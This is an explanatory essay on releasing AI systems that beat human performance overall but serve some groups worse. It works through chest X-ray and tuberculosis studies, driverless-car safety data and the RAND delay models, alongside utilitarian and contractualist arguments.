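# Deploying AI that outperforms people on average but fails particular groups

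## What it means to beat the average and fail a group

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read X-rays, estimate whether defendants will reoffend and drive cars. People also make errors in these jobs, so a natural test of a system is whether it makes fewer errors than they do across everyone it affects. But a system can pass that test and still do badly for a particular group, such as patients with dark skin, if it does well enough for everyone else. Ethicists, engineers and regulators disagree about whether to release such a system, and on what terms.

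Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned to read chest X-rays by matching images with radiologists' reports. On 666 images from a Stanford collection, CheXzero matched or outperformed three board-certified radiologists at spotting fluid around the lungs and two other abnormalities. But the rate at which it missed disease differed more between women and men, and between Black and white patients, than the radiologists' rate did. The contrast with the radiologists was even greater for combined groups such as Black women.

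A system has *aggregate superiority* when it causes fewer errors, or less harm, than people do in total across everyone affected. This is no longer rare in medicine. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI already in clinical use, covering 209,772 patients. The AI was right 81.7% of the time, while human practitioners working on the same cases were right 77.8% of the time.

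A *subgroup* is any set of people who share a trait or situation, whether or not the law protects that trait. Race, sex and age are the usual examples, but the worst failures may affect groups defined in other ways. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, then used a clustering program to sort the test X-rays into 15 groups by their features. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across those groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by patients' records. Some of the spread arose because the condition was much more common in some clusters than in others, though the model's ability to tell sick from healthy also varied. The clusters differed most often in the angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes or other devices, not in demographics. People who have had tuberculosis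 before are also a subgroup, and *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* reports that screening software works less well for them. Another is children near stopped school buses, as described in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

### The human baseline

"Better than people" is ambiguous because it depends on the *human baseline*, the human performance with which someone compares a system. The baseline could be the performance of the average person, of a careful and competent person, or of whatever service people would actually receive without the system.

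Whether an AI outperforms people can depend on which people it is compared with. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, scored readers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.93, clearly above junior trainees (0.84) and senior trainees (0.85). Consultant radiologists scored 0.90, and the AI's lead over them was small enough to be chance (P = .21), although the paper's text calls it significant. According to Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Google's skin-disease software was no worse than dermatologists but better than a general practitioner or nurse.

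The service actually available can be much weaker than the AI. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, studied software that reads chest X-rays in Chinese township health centres. Of 76 cases, the software found 70 and local radiologists found 25, according to the review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* notes that many poorer countries with a lot of tuberculosis lack experts to read the images, so there may be nobody to compare the software with.

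### A worked example

In an invented population of 100,000 patients, 90,000 are in group A and 10,000 are in group B. Doctors misdiagnose 10% of each group. An AI system misdiagnoses 5% of A and 18% of B.

| | Patients | Doctors' errors | AI's errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 4,500 (5%) | −4,500 |
| Group B | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,800 (18%) | +800 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 6,300 (6.3%) | −3,700 |

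The AI has aggregate superiority by a wide margin, but group B suffers 800 more errors than before. This is a net figure, since the AI may well be right about some patients in B whom the doctors would have got wrong. Group B is *relatively worse off*, meaning the system serves it less well than it serves other people. It is also *absolutely worse off*, meaning it does worse with the system than under the human baseline.

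If the doctors' error rate in B were 20% and the AI's were 12%, with A unchanged, the doctors would make 9,000 + 2,000 = 11,000 errors and the AI would make 4,500 + 1,200 = 5,700. B would still be relatively worse off, because the AI's error rate would be 12% there and 5% in A. But B would be absolutely better off, with 800 fewer errors than under the doctors.

These two situations call for different arguments. In the original one, whoever wants to release the AI has to justify 800 extra errors in B by pointing to 4,500 fewer in A, and people in B can object that they are being harmed for someone else's benefit. That objection fails with the changed numbers, because withholding the AI would hurt B as well. A critic has to argue instead that the remaining inequality is itself wrong, or that the developer could and should have done better by B. People can also disagree about whether the inequality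 has grown, because the gap between the groups' error rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, while the ratio of B's error rate to A's rises from 2 to 2.4.

Treating the gap itself as the problem is also risky. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that developers can meet a requirement of equal performance partly by making results worse for the better-served group, which philosophers call *levelling down*. In the changed example, raising the AI's error rate in A to 12% would equalize the error rates, but it would add 6,300 errors and help no one in B.

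The example also shows that the baseline determines whether the AI does better overall and whether it does worse for a particular group. On the original numbers, the AI makes 6,300 errors, so it would do worse overall than specialists who err on 6% of all patients and make 6,000 errors. If patients in B actually depend on an overstretched clinic that gets 25% of them wrong, the AI's 18% error rate is an improvement for them.

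### Why a report of bias may not settle which case it is

Suppose a published evaluation gives only the AI's error rates, 5% for group A and 12% for group B. If doctors err on 20% of group B, the AI makes 800 fewer errors in that group than doctors would. If doctors err on 10%, it makes 200 more. The evaluation would be the same in both cases, and many journalists and researchers would call the result bias in both. The figures that Bissoto and colleagues published also compare the model's results for some patients with its results for others, not with a doctor's.

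Comparing a model with doctors does not necessarily show whether it does worse than they do for a particular group. Yang and colleagues compared the gap in the model's miss rates between two groups with the gap in radiologists' miss rates between the same groups. A model can have the wider gap and still miss fewer sick Black women than radiologists do, if its improvement over radiologists is even larger for white men. The gaps alone therefore do not establish that the models miss more sick patients in marginalized groups than radiologists do, though the abstract is easy to read that way because it says that the models underdiagnose those groups "compared to board-certified radiologists".

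Often there are no subgroup results to argue about. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products, of which only 77 gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and the product's performance in it. An overall figure constrains the subgroup figure surprisingly little. If a product finds a share *S* of all cases, and a subgroup makes up a share *x* of the patients, the worst result compatible with *S* is the one in which every miss falls in that subgroup:

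minimum for the subgroup = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

The formula assumes that the disease is about equally common in the subgroup and outside it. One widely studied chest X-ray product found 84% of cases on average, in studies where women were 47% of patients, so it could have found as few as 66% of cases in women. For a subgroup that makes up 14% of patients, the same average is compatible with finding no cases at all. These are lower bounds, and nobody suggests that the product is really that bad. In the invented example, too, the AI could misdiagnose nearly 55% of group B before it lost its overall lead over the doctors.

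### Missed cases and false alarms

A system can make two kinds of error, and they harm people differently. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a condition whom the system misses. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom it wrongly flags. For a tool that predicts crime, the first rate is measured among people who would offend and the second among people who would not.

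Most such systems produce a score and flag cases that score above a cut-off someone has chosen. A lower cut-off means fewer missed cases and more false alarms. If scores run higher in one group than in another, a single cut-off can have the same effect as a lower one for that group, giving it fewer missed cases but more false alarms.

Bissoto and colleagues' heart model missed disease less often in Black patients but gave them more false alarms. It missed 40% of Black patients with an enlarged heart, against 53% of all patients with one, and wrongly flagged 11% of Black patients without one, against 6% overall. Its accuracy was lower for Black patients, 83% against 87%, largely because patients without the condition far outnumber those with it, so false alarms have a large effect on overall accuracy. Whether the model appears to favour Black patients therefore depends on whether the reader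 is more concerned about missed disease or needless follow-up. Yang and colleagues also found that the two error rates moved in opposite directions across groups, but in their study the groups with more missed illness, including women and Black patients, had fewer false alarms.

The same issue affects claims that a system outperforms people on average. The tuberculosis software found 70 cases and the local radiologists found 25, but among the 3,629 people without the disease, the software raised 198 false alarms and the radiologists raised 25. If all errors count equally, the software did worse, with 204 errors to the radiologists' 76. It did better if missing one case matters more than about four false alarms, because it found 45 more cases and raised 173 more false alarms. That seems very likely for an infectious and treatable disease, but it is a judgement about harm that cannot be derived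 from the error counts.

### Why systems fail particular groups

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) sets out most of the usual causes of these failures. A group may contribute too few training examples. By Vandersluis and Savulescu's count, only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train Google's skin software showed the darkest skin type. Developers may choose a faulty target, as when a commercial program predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs, and so ignored racial differences in access to care. A group's cases may be harder to assess, as when breast tissue obscures part of a chest X-ray. Or the system may be used in a different setting from the one in which it was developed. In the review by Chen and colleagues, this turned a 5.6-point lead over clinicians into a 2.2-point deficit that could be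 due to chance.

A system can fail a group for several reasons at once. Most software for detecting tuberculosis was trained on adults' X-rays, and children's chests look different. *From gaps to progress*, a review of tuberculosis diagnosis in children, reports that one leading product found only 43% to 50% of confirmed cases in children. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) maintained its recommendation that such software may replace human readers, but only for people aged 15 and over.

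The cause matters because it determines the remedy. Petersen and colleagues split a model's expected error in a group into three parts:

expected error = (systematic deviation from the best possible prediction)² + variation between training sets + irreducible error

More examples from the group can reduce the deviation and the variation, but not the irreducible error, which remains for any model with the same inputs. Lowering that error requires better measurements for the group. Faulty targets are harder to detect, because a model trained on biased labels will look accurate on test data with the same bias.

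"Harder cases" is the easiest explanation to abuse, because it can excuse a developer who did not try. It is sometimes correct. Petersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained only on women's chest X-rays still did worse on women than on men for some diseases. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that when a disease looks different in different groups, a performance gap alone is a poor measure of bias. But *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points to later experiments suggesting that the gap between the sexes in two large chest X-ray collections came from how the datasets were assembled, not from anatomy.

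### Four positions on release

One position is that a developer should release a system whenever it reduces total harm. A second is that the developer may release it only if no subgroup ends up worse off than it would be with human service. A third, more demanding position is that unequal performance is itself objectionable, so the developer should wait until the system serves every subgroup about equally well. Vandersluis and Savulescu describe a fourth, *selective deployment*, in which the developer releases the system only for the people or conditions for which it works well and keeps human service for the rest. They contrast this with delaying the system for everyone and with expediting it for everyone.

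## The case for releasing whatever reduces total harm

One argument for releasing any system that reduces total harm appeals to equality: equal harms are equally bad whoever suffers them, so each person's harm should count the same, whatever their group. In the invented medical example, a regulator who withholds the AI avoids 800 extra errors in group B, but leaves group A with 4,500 errors that the AI would have prevented.

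The people harmed by a delay are hard to identify. If a driverless car kills a child, reporters can name the child and the company. But if a human driver kills a child whom a driverless car would have spared, nobody counts that child as a victim of the delay, though the loss is the same. Defenders of the position conclude that withholding a system is also a decision that harms people. They think the developer should release it unless something better is available now, because a fairer system that might exist in three years can't help a patient whom a doctor misdiagnoses this year.

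The argument depends on total harm rather than the number of errors, so it can still favour group B if a wrong diagnosis does patients in B more damage, perhaps because they find it harder to get a second opinion. On the numbers above, the AI remains the better choice unless an error in B does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as an error in A (4,500 ÷ 800). That threshold is lower for anyone who gives extra weight to people who are already badly off, as the priority view recommends.

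### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The economist John Harsanyi offered a reason to add up harms in this way. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined a person choosing between two social arrangements without knowing which member of society they will turn out to be. The person has the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of the *n* members. A rational chooser, Harsanyi argued, would pick the arrangement with the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability:

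expected utility = (1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ = average utility

For a fixed number of people, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total. In the example, the chooser's risk of a wrong diagnosis is 10% with the doctors and 6.3% with the AI. If errors harm everyone equally, the chooser would take the AI, even though they know it would be worse for them if they turn out to be in group B.

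Harsanyi was reviewing *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but reached a different conclusion. Rawls argued that people choosing their society's basic institutions would follow *maximin*, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He did not intend the rule for decisions about single products, but a regulator who applied it to the two groups would favour the doctors, because the error rate for the worst-served group is 10% with the doctors and 18% with the AI.

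Harsanyi thought maximin a bad rule to live by because following it means acting as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. Someone with a dull job offer in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane there might crash, however unlikely that was.

Rawls had also objected that the choosers have no evidence that they are equally likely to end up in each position. Harsanyi replied that the equal chances can instead express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve equal weight. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument less independent than it first appears, because a critic who doubts that fairness means weighing and adding up everyone's interests will also doubt that the imaginary chooser is the right judge.

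Real patients in group B can learn that the AI would raise their risk. Harsanyi would call their preference for the doctors a personal preference, not a moral judgement, and would say the same of patients in group A who prefer the AI because it is better for them. Ex ante contractualists, who ask whether a policy can be justified to each person given that person's prospects, would be less willing to set those preferences aside.

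### Many systems over many years

A defender can also try to show that group B has reason to accept the rule even when its members know which group they are in, because B may lose from one system but gain from many others. Suppose developers release ten systems in ten fields, each affecting the same ten equal-sized groups. Each system causes 4 fewer errors per 100 people in nine of the groups and 8 more per 100 in the remaining group.

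| Who loses | Result for each group after ten systems, per 100 people |
|---|---|
| A different group each time | Every group has 28 fewer errors |
| The same group each time | That group has 80 more errors, and the others have 40 fewer |

If the losing group were random each time, any given group would have about a 1.3% risk of a net loss after ten systems, and less than 0.01% after thirty. A regulator who vetoed every system that made some group worse off would block all of them, and every group would probably be worse off.

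This works only if the stakes are similar across fields and the people who lose survive to benefit from the later gains. Better readings of skin photographs do not make up for deaths on the road, and a group can benefit overall across twenty years while the members whom an early system killed get nothing.

Above all, the long-run argument requires that the losses not keep falling on the same group, and there is reason to expect that they will. AI often fails because it had too few training examples, and a small or poorly recorded group is likely to be short of examples in many fields. Children may be such a group. Tuberculosis software misses many of their cases, and the driverless-car company Waymo had to recall software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. These two cases have different causes and do not establish a pattern. But a regulator who relied on the long-run argument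 would need to track results for each group across fields, and most published tests of commercial radiology products do not report even one product's results by group.

### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

Advocates of driverless cars make the total-harm argument more openly than almost anyone else. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, responded in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard", and that Americans were "quietly accepting" human drivers who kill more than 36,000 people a year. The institute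 cautioned, according to Smart Cities Dive, that the result may not hold for other companies or for places where Waymo has not yet operated.

Some doctors describe self-driving cars as a public health measure. "If this was a disease, we would have declared war," the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin said of road deaths in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025). According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organized an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians, urging governments to remove obstacles to the cars. They wrote that the safety data had "reached a threshold we cannot responsibly ignore". Waymo's own employees wrote the main study they cited. The signatories also asked for standardized federal reporting from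 every company.

Slotkin has compared the situation to a drug trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* sets this beside an opposing use of the same comparison, in which someone who has written a book on driverless cars argues that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. This objection is weak, because researchers do continue trials in which patients die, provided that patients on the drug are not dying more often than the others. Slotkin's comparison has two more serious problems. Unlike patients who join a trial, pedestrians do not agree to share the road with a driverless car. And a trial that ends early because of its overall result may have included too few patients from a particular group to show whether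 the drug harms that group.

The most detailed attempt to put a number on delay came from RAND, a US research organization. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model, which they describe in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, takes several assumptions from the user and calculates yearly deaths with and without the cars. The user has to supply:

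- how much people would drive without the new cars, and how much more or less they would drive with them
- how fast ordinary cars become safer
- when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread
- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether owners can upgrade older ones.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. In the long term, waiting did not save more lives in any of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two:

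| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| About 90% safer than people by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until 80% of US miles are driverless | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Part of the difference arises because the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. But early release brings near-perfection forward by only five years in these scenarios, so much of the gain seems to come from starting to replace human drivers 20 years earlier. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already raised the possibility that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall if early use made them improve quickly enough.

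These projections assumed that consumers could buy a driverless car in 2020, but they could not. Instead, a few fleets of driverless taxis appeared. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had covered about 127 million miles by January 2026. Zipper's figures for US road deaths imply that Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's all-time total was around 0.004% of one year's driving.

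The assumption about learning may have held up worst. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could roughly match early release if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they thought implausible. Yet Waymo reached a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers with a tiny fleet. This does not quite meet their condition, because the figure covers crashes rather than deaths, and Waymo had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. But it does suggest that developers can make cars well over 10% safer than human drivers before mass release. That weakens the case for accepting barely better cars in order to improve them, though not the case for spreading cars that are already much safer.

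Kalra's warning about public anger has held up better. She said a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome, and she favoured a standard somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, though Waymo kept expanding. So even someone who cares only about total harm has to consider how the public will react to particular harms.

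Critics also doubt that fewer crashes per mile will mean fewer deaths. Zipper argues that pleasant, convenient taxis will lead people to travel more by car, which could cancel some or all of the gain. The RAND model accounts for this extra travel only if the user enters it. Its inputs also don't specify who dies, so a future in which deaths fall for passengers and rise for pedestrians would count as a success as long as the total fell.

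### Whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman supposes that driverless cars replace every human driver and US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings near schools, hit by cars speeding through red lights. Koopman expects the public to reject such cars despite the 30,000 lives saved, though the public could be wrong. If nobody could fix the fault, a defender of releasing whatever reduces total harm would have to say that the cars should stay on the road.

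Rawls gave a general reason for resisting that conclusion. A person can sensibly accept the pain of a dentist's visit to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, apply that reasoning across different people. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A patient in group B whom the AI misdiagnoses gains nothing when a stranger in group A gets a correct diagnosis. Robert Nozick made a similar point in a passage that appears in *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005), where he wrote that using someone for another's benefit fails to respect the fact that he is a separate person.

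According to the same post, R. M. Hare replied that caring equally about everyone means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, and that a person who does this has not forgotten that people are separate. A defender can add that the patients in group A are separate persons too. If the regulator withholds the AI, some of them suffer errors it would have prevented, and nobody compensates them either.

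Nozick's objection to using people does not fit the medical example well, because group A gains nothing from the errors in group B and would benefit just as much if B did not exist. Harsanyi made a related reply to Rawls, arguing that denying someone resources to which they had no prior right is not using them as a means. But that reply only partly applies here, because patients in B already had doctors who served them better, and the AI would take that service away. They can complain that the regulator harmed them even if nobody used them. Nozick's objection is much stronger against releasing inferior cars in order to improve them, since developers would be exposing people to danger partly to learn from the crashes.

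In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek rejected adding up harms across people. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger, David, or five others. Taurek saw no reason to save the five just because there are more of them, and suggested tossing a coin to give each person an equal chance. He reasoned that each of the five would lose only their own life, as David would, and nobody would suffer the combined loss. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* explains that he could find no satisfactory meaning for a "worse" outcome except one that is worse for someone. It also points out that the same reasoning would require a coin toss between David and five million people.

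Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered that the idea of a sum of suffering is not mysterious. Fifty headaches in one life involve more suffering than one headache, and so do fifty headaches spread across fifty people, even though nobody feels them all. Taurek had also argued that because David could permissibly save himself instead of the five, a stranger could permissibly save David. Parfit replied that people may give priority to their own lives, but that this does not permit everyone else to do so on their behalf. He thought that saving the greater number follows from equal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

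That last step needs another premise, because a coin toss also treats everyone alike. Equal concern rules out favouring David for his race or wealth, but it doesn't by itself show that five lives outweigh one. Sanders (1988) defends a more modest claim in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive.

Even if Taurek was right, his view would do little to help critics who want the regulator to withhold the AI. It gives the regulator no reason to prefer 6,300 errors to 10,000, but it also gives no reason to protect the 800 people in group B rather than the 4,500 in group A. Few people could accept it as a basis for medicine or road safety, where officials routinely compare numbers of deaths.

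### Release compared with what?

A more practical criticism is that advocates compare releasing a system only with doing nothing. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) accuse promoters of driverless cars of citing worldwide road deaths while neglecting other ways to prevent them. Koopman notes that public transport is safer per passenger-mile than driving, and proposes judging the whole transport system by harm per head of population instead of per mile.

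Part of this criticism does not apply to the position, which requires release only when nothing better is available. A city can also improve its buses and roads while it licenses driverless cars, so the chance to make those improvements is not a reason to keep the cars out unless the cars draw passengers or money away from buses.

The criticism is stronger when the alternative is a different way of releasing the same system. In the medical example, using the AI for group A and keeping doctors for group B would produce 4,500 + 1,000 = 5,500 errors, which is 800 fewer than using the AI for everyone. If a hospital can do this immediately and at little cost, someone who wants to minimize total harm should oppose general release.

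The remaining alternative is to improve the AI first. Suppose the example describes one year's patients, and that a year's work would reduce the AI's error rate in group B from 18% to 5%, bringing total errors down to 5,000. Waiting would result in 3,700 more errors that year than releasing now. If the developer would do the work anyway, releasing now and repairing later is plainly better. But if the developer would lose interest once the product was on sale, the unrepaired AI would cause 1,300 more errors every year than the improved one, and waiting would take just under three years to prevent as many errors as it had caused. RAND raised this worry about cars in 2016, noting that manufacturers might make them only as safe as the rules required. A regulator could try to prevent both sets of errors by permitting release now and withdrawing permission if the developer does not fix the problem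 by a set date, though that threat becomes harder to carry out once hospitals depend on the system.

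## The case that no group may be made worse off than before

Some people hold that gains for group A can never justify losses for group B, so a developer may release a system only if every subgroup does at least as well with it as under the human baseline. This rule would bar the hypothetical medical AI, which raises group B's rate of misdiagnosis from 10% to 18%. It would allow release in the changed version of the example, where the AI serves B less well than A but better than doctors do.

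### Two sets of European advice

The clearest policy version of this case comes from a panel that the European Commission set up in 2019. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), made 20 recommendations on road safety, data and responsibility. The panel's rapporteur, Santoni de Sio (2021), explains in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that its 14 members, including philosophers, lawyers and engineers, spoke for themselves, not for the Commission.

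Under Recommendation 1, manufacturers must ensure that their vehicles do not increase total physical harm to road users, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. The panel added that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers, should face more risk than under the same benchmark. A car that halved road deaths by protecting its passengers would fail this second requirement if it made cycling more dangerous.

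Bonnefon and colleagues also ruled out two ways of avoiding this requirement. Manufacturers may not offer cleaner air or lighter traffic as compensation for physical harm, because the panel thought human dignity forbids trading someone's safety for other social goods. Each new model or update must also meet the requirement on its own. A company could not excuse a model that endangers cyclists by pointing to another that is unusually safe for them, and a regulator could not assume that a group's gains from other systems will make up for its losses from one.

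However, the comparison is always with conventional driving, not with the previous version of the software. If human drivers injured 10 cyclists over some distance, the current software injured 4 and an update injured 7, the update would pass, though cyclists would have good reason to object to it.

The panel wanted a fair benchmark of human drivers in similar weather, on similar roads and in cars with the same modern safety features. This benchmark is harder to beat than the average car. The panel also warned that conclusive figures on injuries and deaths might take decades to collect, so it proposed using near-collisions and tests of single functions, such as recognizing traffic lights, as further evidence.

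Recommendation 5 goes beyond preventing losses. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road, regulators may require cars to slow down near them and give them more room. This may leave other road users less space, but the total harm to them must not rise. Under Recommendation 6, regulators may accept whatever a car does in an unavoidable crash if its behaviour follows from these principles for spreading risk.

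Three years earlier, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had given the German government different advice. It supported licensing automated cars if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called "a positive balance of risks". The commission wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, but it did not ask for a positive balance for each group. It was much stricter about unavoidable crashes. It said that in these crashes programmers must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition, or offset victims against one another, and that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

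The commission did think manufacturers might program cars to minimize the number of victims, provided this reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody knows who those few will be. That reasoning doesn't require equal reductions. If a program cut passengers' risk by 60% and cyclists' by 30%, both groups would have reason to want it. The vaccination argument supports something closer to the European panel's rule that nobody's risk should go up.

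### What each person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, offers a deeper reason to give individuals this kind of protection. It holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates the theory with a choice between killing one man, Bob, and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so the ten million cannot pool their complaints. Bob's complaint is stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong.

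In the medical example, releasing the AI would raise a group B patient's risk of misdiagnosis by 8 percentage points. Withholding it would deny a group A patient a 5-point reduction. If errors are equally harmful, the patient in B has the stronger complaint, and it doesn't matter that A has nine times as many patients.

But Scanlon's test does not fully support the rule that no group may lose. If the AI's error rate in B were 14%, a patient there would face a rate 4 points higher than before, and the patient in A would have the stronger complaint. The test and the rule also conflict when existing service is unequal. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 5% of group A and 25% of group B, and the AI would misdiagnose 6% and 10%. The rule forbids release because A's error rate would rise by one point, even though B's would fall by 15.

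A defender of the rule who wants to block release in these cases must also argue that making someone worse off is harder to justify than failing to make someone better off. Most people accept this about a driver who injures a pedestrian, but it is a much less convincing reason to preserve a medical service that already favours group A.

### Prospects or outcomes

These comparisons took the ex ante approach, using each patient's risk before anyone knew who would be misdiagnosed. Ex post contractualists instead compare the harms that people are expected to end up suffering, and they do not discount a harm because it is unlikely to fall on any particular person.

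A case from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015), retold in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), shows how much the two approaches can differ. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
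| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% risk of death and otherwise stays healthy | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 children, known in advance, die and the rest stay healthy | Certain death | Death |

Rüger supposes that a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. For each child, vaccine 2 is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 and vaccine 1 is worth 8, so anyone who cared only about that child would choose vaccine 2. Frick concludes that the government can justify vaccine 2 to every child, including those who later die, but cannot justify vaccine 3 to the 1,000.

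An ex post contractualist would choose vaccine 1. Among a million children, vaccine 2 will almost certainly leave someone to die, and that person's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg. Choosing vaccine 1 means paralysing a leg in each of a million children to prevent about 1,000 deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning would require governments to ban driving, since some blameless pedestrian will certainly die and no driver would lose as much from a ban. Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998 but later moved away from it.

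When an AI replaces doctors, the ex post approach may forbid less than the ex ante approach, despite its reputation for forbidding too much. Some patients in B will get a wrong diagnosis if the hospital uses the AI, and some in A will get one if it does not. If those errors are equally serious, the strongest complaints on the two sides are equal. Scanlon broke such ties in favor of the side with more people, arguing that ignoring the additional people would treat them as if they were not there. Other philosophers dispute that step, but anyone who accepts it would release the AI, because it prevents more errors in A than it adds in B. The ex ante approach protects group B here only because people know which group they belong to.

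### Whether it matters who can name the victims

If nobody had tested the AI by group, every patient's risk would appear to fall from 10% to 6.3%, and no patient would have an ex ante complaint. Once a test revealed the problem, patients in B would have a strong complaint, even though the AI had not changed.

Rüger thinks this dependence on knowledge discredits the ex ante approach. In one of his cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes a bystander choose between two attacks. Shooting at one box would kill the person inside, Zeta. Shooting at the other 25, which have thicker glass, would only disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. Contractualists would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the single box (an expected 9.62 against 9.52). The ex ante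 approach then lets one person die to spare 25 others a much smaller injury, which is the sort of trade contractualists set out to avoid.

An AI developer could make a release look acceptable by not checking whom it harms. Frick offers a partial answer by considering a vaccine that will fail some children whom only a very expensive test could identify. He would allow its use because there are justifiable limits on what anyone must spend to find out. That reason doesn't apply when the test is cheap. Sorting existing results by age or sex usually costs little, so a developer who didn't do it could not claim to have acted in every patient's interest. Frick's argument addresses most careless releases, but not the opaque boxes, where nobody can find out.

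People often care more about a victim they can name than about an unknown one. Suppose a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead cut each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones's claim to escape certain death is stronger than any other miner's claim to a 2-point reduction in risk. With 1,000 other miners, the safety measures would save 20 lives on average, and Frick accepts that contractualism would then need to be combined with other principles.

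Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives a different reason for favouring identified people. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, whereas the box may be empty. On this view, being identifiable matters only as evidence that a real person has the complaint.

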